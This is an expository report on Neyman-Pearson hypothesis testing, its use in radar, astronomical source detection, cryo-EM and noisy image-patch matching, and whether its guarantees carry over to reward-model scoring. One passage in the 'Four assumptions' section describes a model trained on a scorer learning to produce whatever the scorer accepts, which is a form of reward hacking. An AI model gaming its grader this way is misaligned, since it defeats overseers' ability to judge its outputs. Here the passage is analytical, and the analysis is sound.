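# Neyman-Pearson detection theory in image matching, and whether its optimality carries over to reward-model scoring under noise

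## The Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933 and what it assumes

Neyman-Pearson detection theory is the branch of statistics for making yes-or-no decisions from noisy data. It is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out in 1933 which decision rule detects the most true signals for a given rate of false alarms. Engineers used the result to build radar and sonar detectors. Image-processing researchers later used it to decide whether a noisy image patch matches a template, which is a noise-free reference pattern.

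Anyone who grades an AI system's output faces a similar decision, because they must judge whether the output is good from a score that contains errors. The score can come from a reward model, a verifier or a judge. Developers train a reward model, usually on human comparisons, to give an output a numerical score. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output as correct. A judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. This report calls any of these a "scorer".

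Matching image patches and judging outputs by reward score both involve a noisy observation and a threshold. Whether what is optimal for patches is also optimal for scored outputs depends on what the 1933 lemma assumes. No published work seems to apply the image-matching criterion directly to reward models, so the comparison has to rest on research that applies the lemma, or the related likelihood ratios and ROC curves, to learned scores.

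### Two hypotheses and two errors

A test involves two hypotheses about where the data came from. The null hypothesis is the default, which in image matching is that the patch contains only noise, and in reward-model scoring is that the output is bad. The alternative hypothesis is that the patch contains the template plus noise, or that the output is good. The test itself is a rule that specifies, for each possible observation, whether to reject the null hypothesis.

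A false alarm is rejecting the null when it is true, and a miss is keeping the null when the alternative is true. The power of a test, also called its detection probability, is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. It equals one minus the probability of a miss.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which mistake counts as a false alarm. If the null is "this output is bad", a false alarm means passing a bad output (a false acceptance), and a miss means failing a good one (a false rejection). If the null is "this output is good", these meanings are reversed. Papers on scorers use "positive" in different ways, so "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are the safer terms.

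Statisticians tested hypotheses long before 1933, but they had no general theory of which quantity to compute from the data. R. A. Fisher's 1925 textbook made testing popular across the sciences, but Lehmann (1993) notes in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* that Fisher never asked why his test statistics were the right ones. Pearson was uneasy about the logic of tests and wrote to Neyman about it, apparently towards the end of 1926. Kendall, Bartlett and Page quote Neyman in their account of his life as later admitting that the problem had escaped him until then.

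In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could give valuable evidence about whether one particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run.

One of Neyman and Pearson's examples shows why choosing a test requires a theory. A statistician takes five measurements from a normal population with a known mean and tests whether its standard deviation has a stated value, allowing a false alarm 1% of the time. The test could use the average squared deviation from the known mean, or it could use the sample variance, which measures deviations from the sample's own average. Both tests can meet the 1% limit, so the false-alarm rate alone can't show which is better. But if the true standard deviation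 is twice the stated one, the first test fails to detect this 42% of the time and the second fails 49% of the time.

### The lemma and its proof

Write p₀(x) for the probability of observing x under the null and p₁(x) for its probability under the alternative. For continuous measurements, probability densities take their place. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x).

A ratio of 5 means that the observation is five times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Now fix a false-alarm rate α, and consider the test that

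- rejects the null when L(x) > k,
- keeps it when L(x) < k,
- rejects it with probability γ when L(x) = k,

where k and γ make the false-alarm probability exactly α. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with a false-alarm probability of α or less has greater power.

The coin toss at L(x) = k is a later addition. Neyman and Pearson proved the result for continuous densities, where an exact tie usually has probability zero. With discrete data, ties can have positive probability, and the theorem needs randomization to hold at every α. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives an example with three outcomes, whose probabilities are .80, .05 and .15 under the null and .008, .002 and .99 under the alternative. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test without randomization can reject only on the middle outcome, which gives it a power of .002. A test that rejects one time in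 three when the last outcome appears has the same false-alarm rate and a power of .33. Dudley adds that people very rarely randomize in practice, since no experimenter wants a coin toss to decide the result.

Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, takes the constant k to be the smallest threshold that the likelihood ratio exceeds with probability at most α under the null. If that probability is less than α, the constant γ is the difference divided by the null probability that the likelihood ratio equals k.

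The classical proof is an exchange argument, shown here first for tests without randomization. Let N be the set of observations on which the likelihood-ratio test rejects, and let R be the rejection set of any other test with the same false-alarm probability.

1. Both tests reject on the overlap of N and R, so the overlap contributes equally to both. What remains is A, the part of N outside R, and B, the part of R outside N.
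2. N and R have the same probability under the null, so A and B do too.
3. Every observation in A lies inside N, so p₁ is at least k times p₀ there. The probability of A under the alternative is therefore at least k times its probability under the null.
4. Every observation in B lies outside N, so p₁ is at most k times p₀ there. The probability of B under the alternative is at most k times its probability under the null.
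5. Since the null probabilities of A and B are equal, A has at least as much probability as B under the alternative. Swapping A for B can only lose power.

*Hypothesis Testing* (Mao, 2022) extends the proof to randomized tests with one more line. Let φ*(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio test rejects on seeing x, and φ(x) the same probability for any rival test. Then (φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (p₁(x) − k·p₀(x)) is never negative, because φ* is 1 where the second bracket is positive and 0 where it is negative, and φ must lie between 0 and 1. Summing over all x shows that the gain in power is at least k times the difference in false-alarm rates, which is zero or more because the rival test's rate may not exceed α. Mao also proves a converse, that any most powerful test must agree with the likelihood-ratio test everywhere except at ties and on observations of total probability zero.

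### A worked example

Suppose that an observation can take five values, with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Under the null | Under the alternative | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | .30 | .15 | 0.5 |
| 3 | .15 | .30 | 2 |
| 4 | .04 | .20 | 5 |
| 5 | .01 | .30 | 30 |

The likelihood-ratio test adds outcomes to the rejection region in descending order of their likelihood ratios until the false-alarm rate reaches 5%. Outcome 5 contributes .01 and outcome 4 contributes .04, so the region contains only these two. The power is .30 + .20 = .50.

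A rival test might reject on outcome 5 and, with probability 4/15, on outcome 3. Its false-alarm rate is .01 + (4/15)(.15) = .05, the same as before, but its power is .30 + (4/15)(.30) = .38. The exchange argument accounts for the gap exactly. The rival test moves .04 of null probability from a likelihood ratio of 5, where it would add .20 to the power, to a ratio of 2, where it adds only .08.

If the tester allows a false alarm rate of .10, rejecting only on outcomes 4 and 5 leaves the rate .05 below that limit. Outcome 3 has a null probability of .15, so the best test also rejects on it one time in three, which raises the power to .60.

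### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A scorer only needs to put observations in the same order as the likelihood ratio L, without outputting a ratio or even a probability. If its score is s = g(L), where g is strictly increasing, then L(x) > k exactly when s(x) > g(k), so both tests reject the null hypothesis for the same observations.

Engineers rely on this constantly, usually by taking logarithms. Nowak (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Detectors*, works through n independent measurements with Gaussian noise of variance σ², where the mean is zero under the null and some positive μ under the alternative. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

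(μ/σ²) · (sum of the measurements) − nμ²/(2σ²).

The likelihood ratio increases with the sum of the measurements, so the most powerful test compares that sum with a threshold. In the same way, a laser radar that receives more photons on average when a target is present only has to count them, as Bell (2004) shows in *The Neyman-Pearson Lemma*. The matched filter, which radar engineers use to find a known waveform, can be derived in the same way.

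Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection probability against false-alarm probability as the threshold moves. In the five-outcome example, it starts at (0, 0), where the test never rejects, passes through (.01, .30), (.05, .50), (.20, .80) and (.50, .95), and ends at (1, 1). Randomizing at the thresholds gives the straight segments between these points. Their slopes, 30, 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, are the likelihood ratios in the table.

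If the threshold is lowered slightly from k, the test also rejects on a thin slice of observations whose likelihood ratio is close to k. This slice is about k times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The detection probability therefore rises by about k times as much as the false-alarm probability, so the slope of the optimal curve at that point is k. As the threshold falls, so does the slope, which makes the curve concave.

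*Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) considers thresholding a continuous score directly, without computing a likelihood ratio. The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold still equals the ratio of the score's two densities at that value. If the curve is concave, this ratio rises with the score, and thresholding is the best possible test that uses only the score. If the curve is not concave, some higher scores are weaker evidence for the alternative than some lower ones. A scorer can have a perfectly concave curve even if it discards most of the information that distinguishes good outputs from bad, because the guarantee doesn't cover tests that use information beyond the score.

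Accuracy alone doesn't show where the threshold lies. The article on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two imaginary people who try to recognize faces they saw earlier, with half of the test faces old and half new. One recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly recognizes 16% of the new ones. The other recognizes 98% of the old faces and wrongly recognizes 50% of the new ones. Their overall accuracy is 84% and 74%, but their memories are equally good if memory strength follows a normal distribution with the same spread for old and new faces. Both results then lie on the ROC curve for distributions with means two standard deviations apart, and the two people differ only in how readily they say yes. A third person with the same memory who allowed just 5% false alarms would recognize about 64% of the old faces.

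### Choosing a point on the curve

The lemma determines which curve is best, but not which point on it to use. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice of point to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger to the community. They wrote that striking the balance "must be left to the investigator". Neyman (1957) still held that the choice of false-alarm rate was entirely up to the experimenter.

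Neyman and Pearson wanted to avoid using a prior, the probability that each hypothesis is true before the data come in. According to Lehmann, this was part of the motivation for their work, and Fisher also wanted to do without priors. A fixed false-alarm rate requires no prior, but it doesn't directly measure how often an alarm is right, which many users want to know.

If only 1% of cases in the five-outcome example are real signals, then 100 out of 10,000 cases are real, and the most powerful 5% test detects 50 of them. The other 9,900 cases produce 495 false alarms, so only 50 of the 545 detections, or about 9%, are real, even though no other test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects more of the signals. The same problem arises in filtering AI outputs when a task is hard and few attempts succeed. Most of the outputs that pass can be bad even if the scorer passes only a small fraction of the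 bad ones.

A Bayesian puts the base rate and the costs of the errors into the threshold. Dudley's version of the rule is to reject the null when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(probability of the null × cost of a false alarm) / (probability of the alternative × cost of a miss).

When 1% of cases are real signals and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold in the example is 99. No outcome has a likelihood ratio that high, so the best policy is never to reject. The 5% test corresponds to a threshold between 2 and 5, so anyone who uses it at this base rate is treating a miss as about 20 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

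Costs can also lower the threshold. In one of Dudley's exercises, 1% of a population has a disease, a missed case costs $600,000, and a false alarm costs $500. The threshold is about 0.08, so acting lowers the expected cost even when a result is up to twelve times as likely in a healthy person as in a sick one.

Despite the old dispute over priors, the two approaches choose from the same family of tests. Tabri shows that minimizing a weighted sum of the two error probabilities leads to a likelihood-ratio test whose threshold is the weight on false alarms, and that the best test at a fixed false-alarm rate also minimizes such a sum for some weight. This weight is the slope of the ROC curve at the point chosen. Their proponents disagree about whether anyone knows enough about costs and base rates to set the slope directly.

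### Four assumptions

The proof is short because it takes a good deal for granted.

The lemma assumes that the tester knows both distributions completely. *Concentration and ROC Curves, Revisited* (2021) states that an optimal rule exists "as long as the two probability measures compared are completely specified". Fisher objected that the frequency of misses depends on how closely the rival hypothesis resembles the null, and that nobody can calculate it from the null alone. Lehmann reports the objection but still treats power as useful, for example in deciding how large a sample to collect. Estimating the distributions from data does not remove the difficulty. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* points out that the likelihood ratio is harder to estimate than the densities, because a small error in the denominator can become a large error in the ratio. In the five-outcome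 example, suppose the null probability of outcome 5 is .03, not .01 as the tester believes, and the extra .02 comes from outcome 1. The ratio for outcome 5 is then 10 instead of 30, and the test's false-alarm rate is 7% instead of 5%.

The lemma assumes that each hypothesis specifies a single distribution. Neyman and Pearson called such a hypothesis simple, and called a hypothesis composite if it leaves some quantity open, such as the strength of the signal. Sometimes one test is best for every possible value of that quantity, but often none is. The usual substitute then compares the best fit under each hypothesis, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes, but the lemma does not guarantee that this test is optimal.

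The lemma assumes a single test, with the loss from each kind of error fixed beforehand. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one decision, and across 20 independent tests of true nulls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) replaces the lemma's single loss function with several possible ones, and finds that admissible tests, meaning those that no other test can improve on, then always involve randomization, even when the data are continuous.

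Neyman and Pearson noted a related limit in a footnote about samples that someone intends to use if they are accepted and discard if they are rejected. They wrote that other ideas of value might then apply, and that the problem would no longer be simply to tell two hypotheses apart. People who score AI outputs to keep the best ones are in much the same position.

Finally, the lemma assumes that the data do not change in response to the test. The probabilities p₀ and p₁ stay the same whichever rejection region the tester picks, and every step of the exchange argument depends on this. Noise in an image does not depend on which patterns the detector accepts, but a model trained on a scorer's verdicts gets information about what the scorer accepts from each reward. If the model learned to produce outcome 5 whenever its output was bad, the test in the example would pass every bad output, and its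 false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 100% even though the test had not changed.

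## Finding a known pattern in noise, from radar to telescope images

Radar engineers work under conditions that suit the Neyman-Pearson lemma well. They know the shape of the transmitted pulse, so they know roughly what an echo will look like. Much of the noise comes from the receiver's own electronics, and they can measure it when there is no echo. Astronomers who search images for faint stars have similar advantages.

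### From radar receivers to images

Dwight North of RCA Laboratories studied how small a radar echo an operator could pick out from noise. *An Analysis of the factors which determine signal/noise discrimination in pulsed-carrier systems* (North, 1963) relates the size of that echo to the pulse energy, the repetition rate and the design of the receiver. The work dates from June 1943 and circulated as a classified report during the war. It first became readily available to engineers in a reprint, which Blake (1963) introduced in *Preface to North paper*.

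Engineers now call North's solution the matched filter. It multiplies the incoming signal by a copy of the expected pulse and adds up the products, so the moments when the pulse is strong count most. In white noise, no other linear filter gives a higher output signal-to-noise ratio. *The ubiquitous matched filter* (2012) recounts that J. H. Van Vleck and David Middleton also derived the filter, in a 1946 paper that grew out of Middleton's wartime work. Secrecy slowed the filter's spread, and Turin (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that security rules kept several groups working on the same problem from sharing results. When Turin joined Hughes Aircraft in 1956, few people there knew about matched filters.

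A high signal-to-noise ratio does not guarantee the best decisions, because some nonlinear rule might do better. Woodward's *Theory of Radar Information* started from probabilities instead and arrived at the same filter as Van Vleck and Middleton. *The theory of signal detectability*, by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), then treated the general problem of deciding whether a varying voltage contains a signal. They concluded that the receiver should output the likelihood ratio, whether the goal is Neyman and Pearson's or one of the others then in use. They also drew ROC curves for particular kinds of signal. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), colleagues soon applied the theory to human perception.

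The theory works for images as well as voltages because the measurements can come from neighboring pixels or successive moments. A star is effectively a point of light, which a telescope blurs into a small patch called the point-spread function. Stars in the same part of an image have nearly the same blur pattern, so an astronomer can use that pattern as the template.

### Correlation as a likelihood ratio

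Suppose that a patch has n pixels with values x₁, …, xₙ, and that the template has values s₁, …, sₙ. Under the null hypothesis, the patch contains only white Gaussian noise. This means that each pixel's noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², independently of the other pixels. Under the alternative, each pixel contains sᵢ plus the same kind of noise. The likelihood ratio for one pixel is

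exp(−(xᵢ − sᵢ)²/2σ²) / exp(−xᵢ²/2σ²) = exp((sᵢxᵢ − sᵢ²/2)/σ²),

because the xᵢ² terms cancel. The pixels are independent, so their ratios multiply and the logarithms add:

log L(x) = (1/σ²) · Σ sᵢxᵢ − (1/2σ²) · Σ sᵢ².

The second sum does not depend on the data and can go into the threshold. The remaining sum, Σ sᵢxᵢ, is the correlation between the patch and the template, which the matched filter also computes. The lemma therefore strengthens North's result. Ofek and Zackay (2017) point out in *Optimal matched filter in the low-number count Poisson noise regime* that the matched filter is the best of all tests in Gaussian noise, not only the best linear one.

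The test also doesn't require the brightness of the pattern. Doubling every sᵢ doubles every correlation, which leaves the ranking of patches unchanged, so the same test is most powerful for every positive brightness. (Matching becomes harder when the background level and contrast of the patch are unknown too.)

To calculate the detection probability, divide the correlation by σ√(Σ sᵢ²). The result follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is zero under the null and

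d = √(Σ sᵢ²) / σ

under the alternative. This separation d determines the whole ROC curve. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the detection probability at false-alarm rate α is

Q(Q⁻¹(α) − d).

*Packet Detection in a Filter Bank-Based Ultra-Wideband Communication System* (2025) uses the same formula to detect whether a data packet has reached a radio receiver.

A template of 64 pixels, each with an amplitude of half the noise standard deviation, gives a separation of √(64 × 0.25) = 4. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09 standard deviations, so the detection probability is Q(3.09 − 4), or about 82%. A test that used only one of these pixels would detect the pattern about 0.5% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

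### Whitening correlated noise

Noise in neighboring pixels often rises and falls together. If C is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records the variance of each pixel and the covariance of each pair, the log-likelihood ratio becomes

log L(x) = sᵀC⁻¹x − ½ sᵀC⁻¹s.

Engineers usually compute it in two steps. First, they choose a matrix W for which WᵀW = C⁻¹ and multiply both the data and the template by W. This step is called whitening because it makes the noise white. Then they correlate Wx with Ws as before. The squared separation is now sᵀC⁻¹s.

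A two-pixel example shows the effect of whitening. Suppose the noise in each pixel has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. A pattern that adds 1 to both pixels looks much like the noise, so its squared separation is 2/(1 + 0.8), or about 1.1. A pattern that adds 1 to one pixel and subtracts 1 from the other looks quite unlike the noise, so its squared separation is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. In white noise with the same variance, both values would be 2.

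*Robust Data Interpretation for Perturbed Nulling Interferometers* (2025) applies the Neyman-Pearson test to whitened data from an instrument that combines beams of starlight so that they cancel, which makes planets near the star easier to see. The test assumes the planet's signal is already known, so the paper uses its performance as an upper bound on what a detector could achieve.

### Searching many positions

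Astronomers rarely know where a star will be, so they compute the correlation at every position in the image. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, searching a million empty positions produces about 1,000 false alarms. Neighboring patches overlap, so the false alarms tend to clump together, but this doesn't change their average number.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in a million leaves about one false alarm in the whole image. The threshold rises from 3.09 to 4.75 standard deviations, and the probability of detecting the 64-pixel pattern falls from .82 to about .23. To get back to .82, the pattern would have to cover about 128 pixels at the same amplitude. The test is still the most powerful at each position, but because the search covers so many positions, the astronomer has to use a point on its ROC curve with a lower detection probability. The same problem affects anyone who keeps the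 highest-scoring of many AI outputs, because each extra output is another chance for a scoring error to produce the highest score.

Searches for molecules inside cells are much larger. *Leopard-EM* (Giammar, Dickerson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches electron-microscope images of frozen cells for a known molecule. The software whitens the image and correlates it with projections of a three-dimensional model of the molecule. The molecule could face any direction and lie at various depths, so a standard search uses 1.58 million orientations at 13 focus settings, or about 20.6 million templates. For an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, this requires about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ correlations.

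*A new statistical metric for robust target detection in cryo-EM* (Zhang, Cossio and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold that allows an average of one false positive per image if the correlations follow a Gaussian distribution. For a search of this size, the threshold is about 7.8 standard deviations. The correlation for the 64-pixel pattern would exceed it about 7 times in 100,000.

Ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, are large enough to stand out even so. Giammar and colleagues detected 12,357 large ribosomal subunits in 70 images of yeast cells. A search for the main part of the small subunit found only 1,172. But the small subunit sits in a predictable position next to the large one, so they searched again only near the large subunits they had already found, and detected a small subunit beside 72% of them, about eight times as many as before. They still used correlation, but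 making far fewer comparisons let them lower the threshold to a level that allowed one false positive per 200 particles.

The template must also be accurate. When Giammar and colleagues deliberately set the pixel size wrong by 2%, the match scores fell by about 20%. Pixel size errors of more than 1% are common in such data.

### Counting photons

The Gaussian model works well when every pixel collects many photons, but in an X-ray image, most pixels may contain none. When photons arrive independently at a steady average rate, their counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of counting x photons is λˣe^(−λ)/x! when the mean is λ.

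Let the background contribute B counts per pixel on average. Let a source contribute F counts in total, of which the telescope's blur pattern puts a share Pᵢ into pixel i. For one pixel, the factorials cancel and the likelihood ratio is

(1 + FPᵢ/B)^xᵢ · e^(−FPᵢ).

The shares add up to 1, so taking logarithms and summing over pixels gives

log L(x) = Σ xᵢ ln(1 + FPᵢ/B) − F.

This is still a weighted sum of pixel values, with different weights, and a computer can calculate it quickly for every position in an image. When the source is faint compared with the background, ln(1 + FPᵢ/B) is close to FPᵢ/B, so the weights are proportional to the blur pattern and the sum becomes the ordinary matched filter. When there is hardly any background, the weights fall off much more slowly away from the center, because background photons are so rare that even one photon at the edge of the patch is good evidence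 of a source. For example, with a background of 0.005 counts per pixel, a source of 3 counts and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels, a photon four pixels from the center gets 45% of the weight of a central photon, compared with 14% if the weights followed the blur pattern.

Ofek and Zackay measured how much this matters. They simulated a million small images, each with one source of known brightness, and compared three filters at a false-alarm rate of .001. One used the Poisson weights and another the blur pattern. The third was the Mexican-hat wavelet, a central peak surrounded by a negative ring, which a popular X-ray detection program uses. At a background of .005 counts per pixel, the results were:

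| Filter | Share of 5-count sources detected | Source brightness at which half are detected |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson weights | 81% | 3.0 counts |
| Blur pattern | 75% | 3.3 counts |
| Mexican-hat wavelet | 71% | 3.6 counts |

Filtering with the blur pattern therefore loses six percentage points, and a source has to be about 10% brighter to have a 50% chance of being detected. At a background of 0.1 counts per pixel, the blur pattern did almost as well as the Poisson weights. The wavelet detected 10-count sources only 40% as often as the best filter.

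These losses are modest partly because Ofek and Zackay recalculated the threshold for each filter under Poisson noise. Keeping a Gaussian threshold would do more damage. Suppose an astronomer sums the counts in a box where the background averages one count. The Gaussian threshold for a false-alarm rate of one in a million is 5.75 counts, but a Poisson background reaches 6 counts about 6 times in 10,000, almost 600 times the intended rate.

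Finding the right threshold used to take many simulations. The developers of the program that uses the wavelet filtered about 50,000 simulated blank images to calibrate false-alarm rates down to about one in ten million. *Fast and accurate false-alarm probabilities for linear detection statistics in Poisson noise* (Soumagnac, Ofek and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct calculation. Each background photon adds the weight of the pixel it hits, and the number of photons is itself Poisson, so the total follows a distribution that statisticians already know how to compute. For a filter of 5 by 5 pixels, the calculation took about 30 milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds for simulation, and the thresholds agreed to within 1%. The calculation gives the false-alarm rate at a single position, so the astronomer still has to allow for the number of positions searched.

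Unlike in the Gaussian case, the best weights depend on the brightness F, which the astronomer doesn't know, so no single test is most powerful for every brightness. But in Ofek and Zackay's simulations, using one reasonable value of F for all sources usually reduced the number of detections by about 1% or less.

### Why astronomers can trust the noise model

In photon counting, the physics of the sensor determines the distribution under the null. Background photons arrive independently, so their counts follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its mean, B. An astronomer who measures the average background can therefore calculate how often extreme counts should occur, even though such counts are too rare to measure directly.

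Astronomers can check their noise model against blank sky. Ofek and Zackay recommend detecting the sources, estimating the background from the areas without any, and running the detection again. In a million blank pixels with an average of .005 counts each, about 4,975 should contain one photon and about 12 should contain two. If hundreds contain two, the noise model is wrong. Camera users can also measure electronic noise by taking exposures with the shutter closed, and find pixels that are more sensitive than others by photographing an evenly lit surface. No comparable physical law governs a reward model's scores for bad outputs, which depend on the prompts and on the model that wrote the outputs.

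Soumagnac, Ofek and colleagues (2024), in *X-Sifter*, built the Poisson detector into software for the Chandra X-ray telescope. Chandra's blur and background vary across the detector, so the software divides each sensor chip into 256 sectors and handles three energy bands separately. It also discards data from solar flares and flags faulty pixels, since a single bad value can dominate a weighted sum. They tested the software by adding artificial sources to a real image, with the brightness set so that the significance should be four standard deviations. Over 10,000 repetitions, the measured significances clustered around four.

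In ten real observations, the software detected 179 sources, including 55 that were missing from the Chandra catalog, and missed only two catalogued sources. The 55 were all close to the threshold, where false alarms would be most common. The team therefore examined five observations of regions that Chandra had viewed repeatedly. Ten of the 23 detections there had no match in the catalog, and the team attributed all ten to sources that change over time. With no false alarms among the 23 detections, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate was 16%. This result is reassuring, but 23 detections are far too few to confirm a very low false-alarm rate directly.

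Cells are a harder case because a molecule is surrounded by other molecules rather than random noise. When Giammar and colleagues searched 28 images for the proteasome, a protein complex that breaks down other proteins, the Gaussian model predicted about 28 false positives. They found only 17 detections, several of them very unlikely to be noise, and concluded that the model overestimates false positives in cells. But they had already excluded obvious matches to membranes, a kind of false alarm that the Gaussian model leaves out.

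Sometimes the noise that matters most is hard to model from the physics of the sensor. In images of planets around other stars, leftover starlight forms speckles that are far brighter than the planets and differ between observations. Flasseur, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a model of non-stationary nuisances with non-local correlations for object detection*, estimated the covariance of this noise from the observations themselves. They had only about 50 frames of roughly a million pixels each, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, so they allowed each pixel to depend directly on only a few others. They chose how many by testing how well the model predicted held-out frames. They had to mask bright sources first, because the model could otherwise have learned to treat them as noise.

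Their detector whitens the images with this covariance and correlates them with the expected pattern. It is a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which replaces an unknown quantity, here the planet's brightness, with its best-fitting value. Flasseur and colleagues compared detectors on 13 sets of images from the Very Large Telescope in Chile, at a setting where 0.5% of detections were false. Their detector found 78% of the real sources, compared with 75% for the two best alternatives and about 50% for two simpler methods. With only 72 real sources, a three-point lead is weak evidence that it is better. The lead was larger for artificial planets added to real images, where their detector found 86% and the best alternative, which includes a neural network, found 77%.

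## Matching image patches when content and contrast are unknown

An astronomer searching for a star knows what it will look like in the image, but many image-processing programs have no such template. To remove noise from a photograph, for example, a program can look for patches that show the same thing and average them. Because all the patches are noisy, the program has to decide whether two of them differ because of the noise or because they show different things. Even when a clean template exists, the pattern may appear in the image at a different contrast, as a window frame does in sun and in shade.

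*How to compare noisy patches?* (Deledalle, Denis and Tupin, 2012) treats the comparison of two noisy patches as a hypothesis test. *Template Matching with Noisy Patches* (Deledalle, Denis and Tupin, 2013) extends the approach to comparing a noisy patch with a template of unknown contrast. Deledalle's doctoral thesis, *Débruitage d'images au-delà du bruit additif gaussien* (2011), gives the derivations and detailed results behind the 2012 article.

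### Why no single test is best

The two noisy patches v₁ and v₂ come from noise-free patches u₁ and u₂. The null hypothesis is that u₁ and u₂ are the same, and the alternative is that they differ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the most powerful test if u₁ and u₂ were known, but knowing them would already show whether they match. Because they are unknown, both hypotheses are composite, meaning that each allows infinitely many noise-free patches.

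A single test can sometimes be optimal even when the hypotheses are composite. For example, correlating an image with a known template of a star is uniformly most powerful, meaning that it is the best test whatever the star's brightness.

No uniformly most powerful test exists for comparing two noisy patches, because the best test depends on how the scenes differ. For single-pixel patches with Gaussian noise, the best test rejects the null when v₂ − v₁ is large if the second scene is brighter, and when v₁ − v₂ is large if it is darker. Suppose the true difference is three times the standard deviation of v₂ − v₁. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a one-sided test in the correct direction detects the difference 91% of the time, while a two-sided test, which splits the 5% between the two directions, detects it 85% of the time. Patches of 64 pixels can differ in far more ways, so not knowing how they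 differ lowers the detection rate much more.

Deledalle cites a result from Kendall and Stuart's statistics textbook showing that any criterion for this problem performs worse than some other criterion at some false-alarm rate. Deledalle concludes that looking for a universal criterion is futile.

A Bayesian can avoid the difficulty by assigning a prior probability to every possible noise-free patch and averaging the likelihoods. This turns each hypothesis into a single distribution, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies again, and the test is optimal if the prior is correct. But nobody has a complete prior for the contents of photographs, and the averages can be hard to compute.

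### Replacing the unknowns with their best fits

The GLR needs no prior. Here it replaces each unknown patch with the one that makes the data most probable:

GLR(v₁, v₂) = maxᵤ [p(v₁|u) · p(v₂|u)] / (maxᵤ p(v₁|u) · maxᵤ p(v₂|u)).

The numerator fits one patch u to both observations, while the denominator fits a separate patch to each. The null hypothesis is in the numerator, unlike in the ratio L(x) used for the lemma, so a small GLR is evidence against a match. Its negative logarithm is a score that is zero for a perfect match and rises as the patches become less alike.

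With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the best common patch is the average of v₁ and v₂, and the best separate patches are v₁ and v₂ themselves. Substituting these gives

−log GLR = Σ (v₁ᵢ − v₂ᵢ)² / 4σ².

When the noise is Gaussian, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) is the sum of squared differences, which programmers were already using to compare patches.

Radar images have a different kind of noise, called speckle, which is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones. Its usual model is the gamma distribution, with a standard deviation proportional to the brightness. If each pixel is an average of L independent measurements, then

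−log GLR = 2L · Σ log[(v₁ᵢ + v₂ᵢ) / (2√(v₁ᵢv₂ᵢ))].

This depends only on the ratio of the two pixel values. For Poisson noise, as in photon counting,

−log GLR = Σ {v₁ᵢ log v₁ᵢ + v₂ᵢ log v₂ᵢ − (v₁ᵢ + v₂ᵢ) log[(v₁ᵢ + v₂ᵢ)/2]}.

Two pairs of pixels with the same difference in brightness show the effect:

| Pixel values | Squared difference | Gamma score (L = 1) | Poisson score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 100 | 0.118 | 1.70 |
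| 100 and 110 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.24 |

Noise is weaker in dark areas, so it is less likely to produce a difference of 10 between matching pixels there than in bright areas. Squared differences don't account for this, so a program that uses them with a single threshold will find too many matches in dark areas and too few in bright ones.

Some earlier criteria used only the numerator, which measures how probable the two patches are if they match. Such criteria can score a patch as less similar to its own copy than to a different patch. For gamma noise with L = 1, one of them is proportional to 1/(v₁ + v₂)², so a pixel of brightness 2 scores 1/16 with an identical pixel but 1/9 with a pixel of brightness 1. Yianilos called this the self-recognition paradox in 1995. Dividing by the denominator removes it, because the GLR of any patch with itself is 1.

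### Which guarantees remain

When the noise is weak, the best-fitting patches are close to the true ones, so the GLR is close to the likelihood ratio we would compute if we knew the true patches. Deledalle lists two guarantees that hold in this limit. The false-alarm rate at a given threshold no longer depends on what the patches show, so one threshold works for the whole image. The GLR also becomes the most powerful invariant test, meaning the most powerful among tests whose result doesn't change if, for example, every pixel value is squared.

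Neither guarantee covers power at low signal-to-noise ratios. Deledalle notes that for some applications Kim and Hero (2001) had already found invariant tests that outperform the GLR at these ratios. The GLR's weakness is its reliance on best fits. With two patches of 64 pixels, the alternative hypothesis has 128 unknown values and 128 measurements, so it fits the data perfectly, including the noise. Better estimates of the noise-free patches can help. Deledalle's *Publications* lists a 2013 method by Su and colleagues that detects changes between radar images using estimates from a denoised series of images, and reports that it performed well compared with the GLR.

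### How the GLR performed on images

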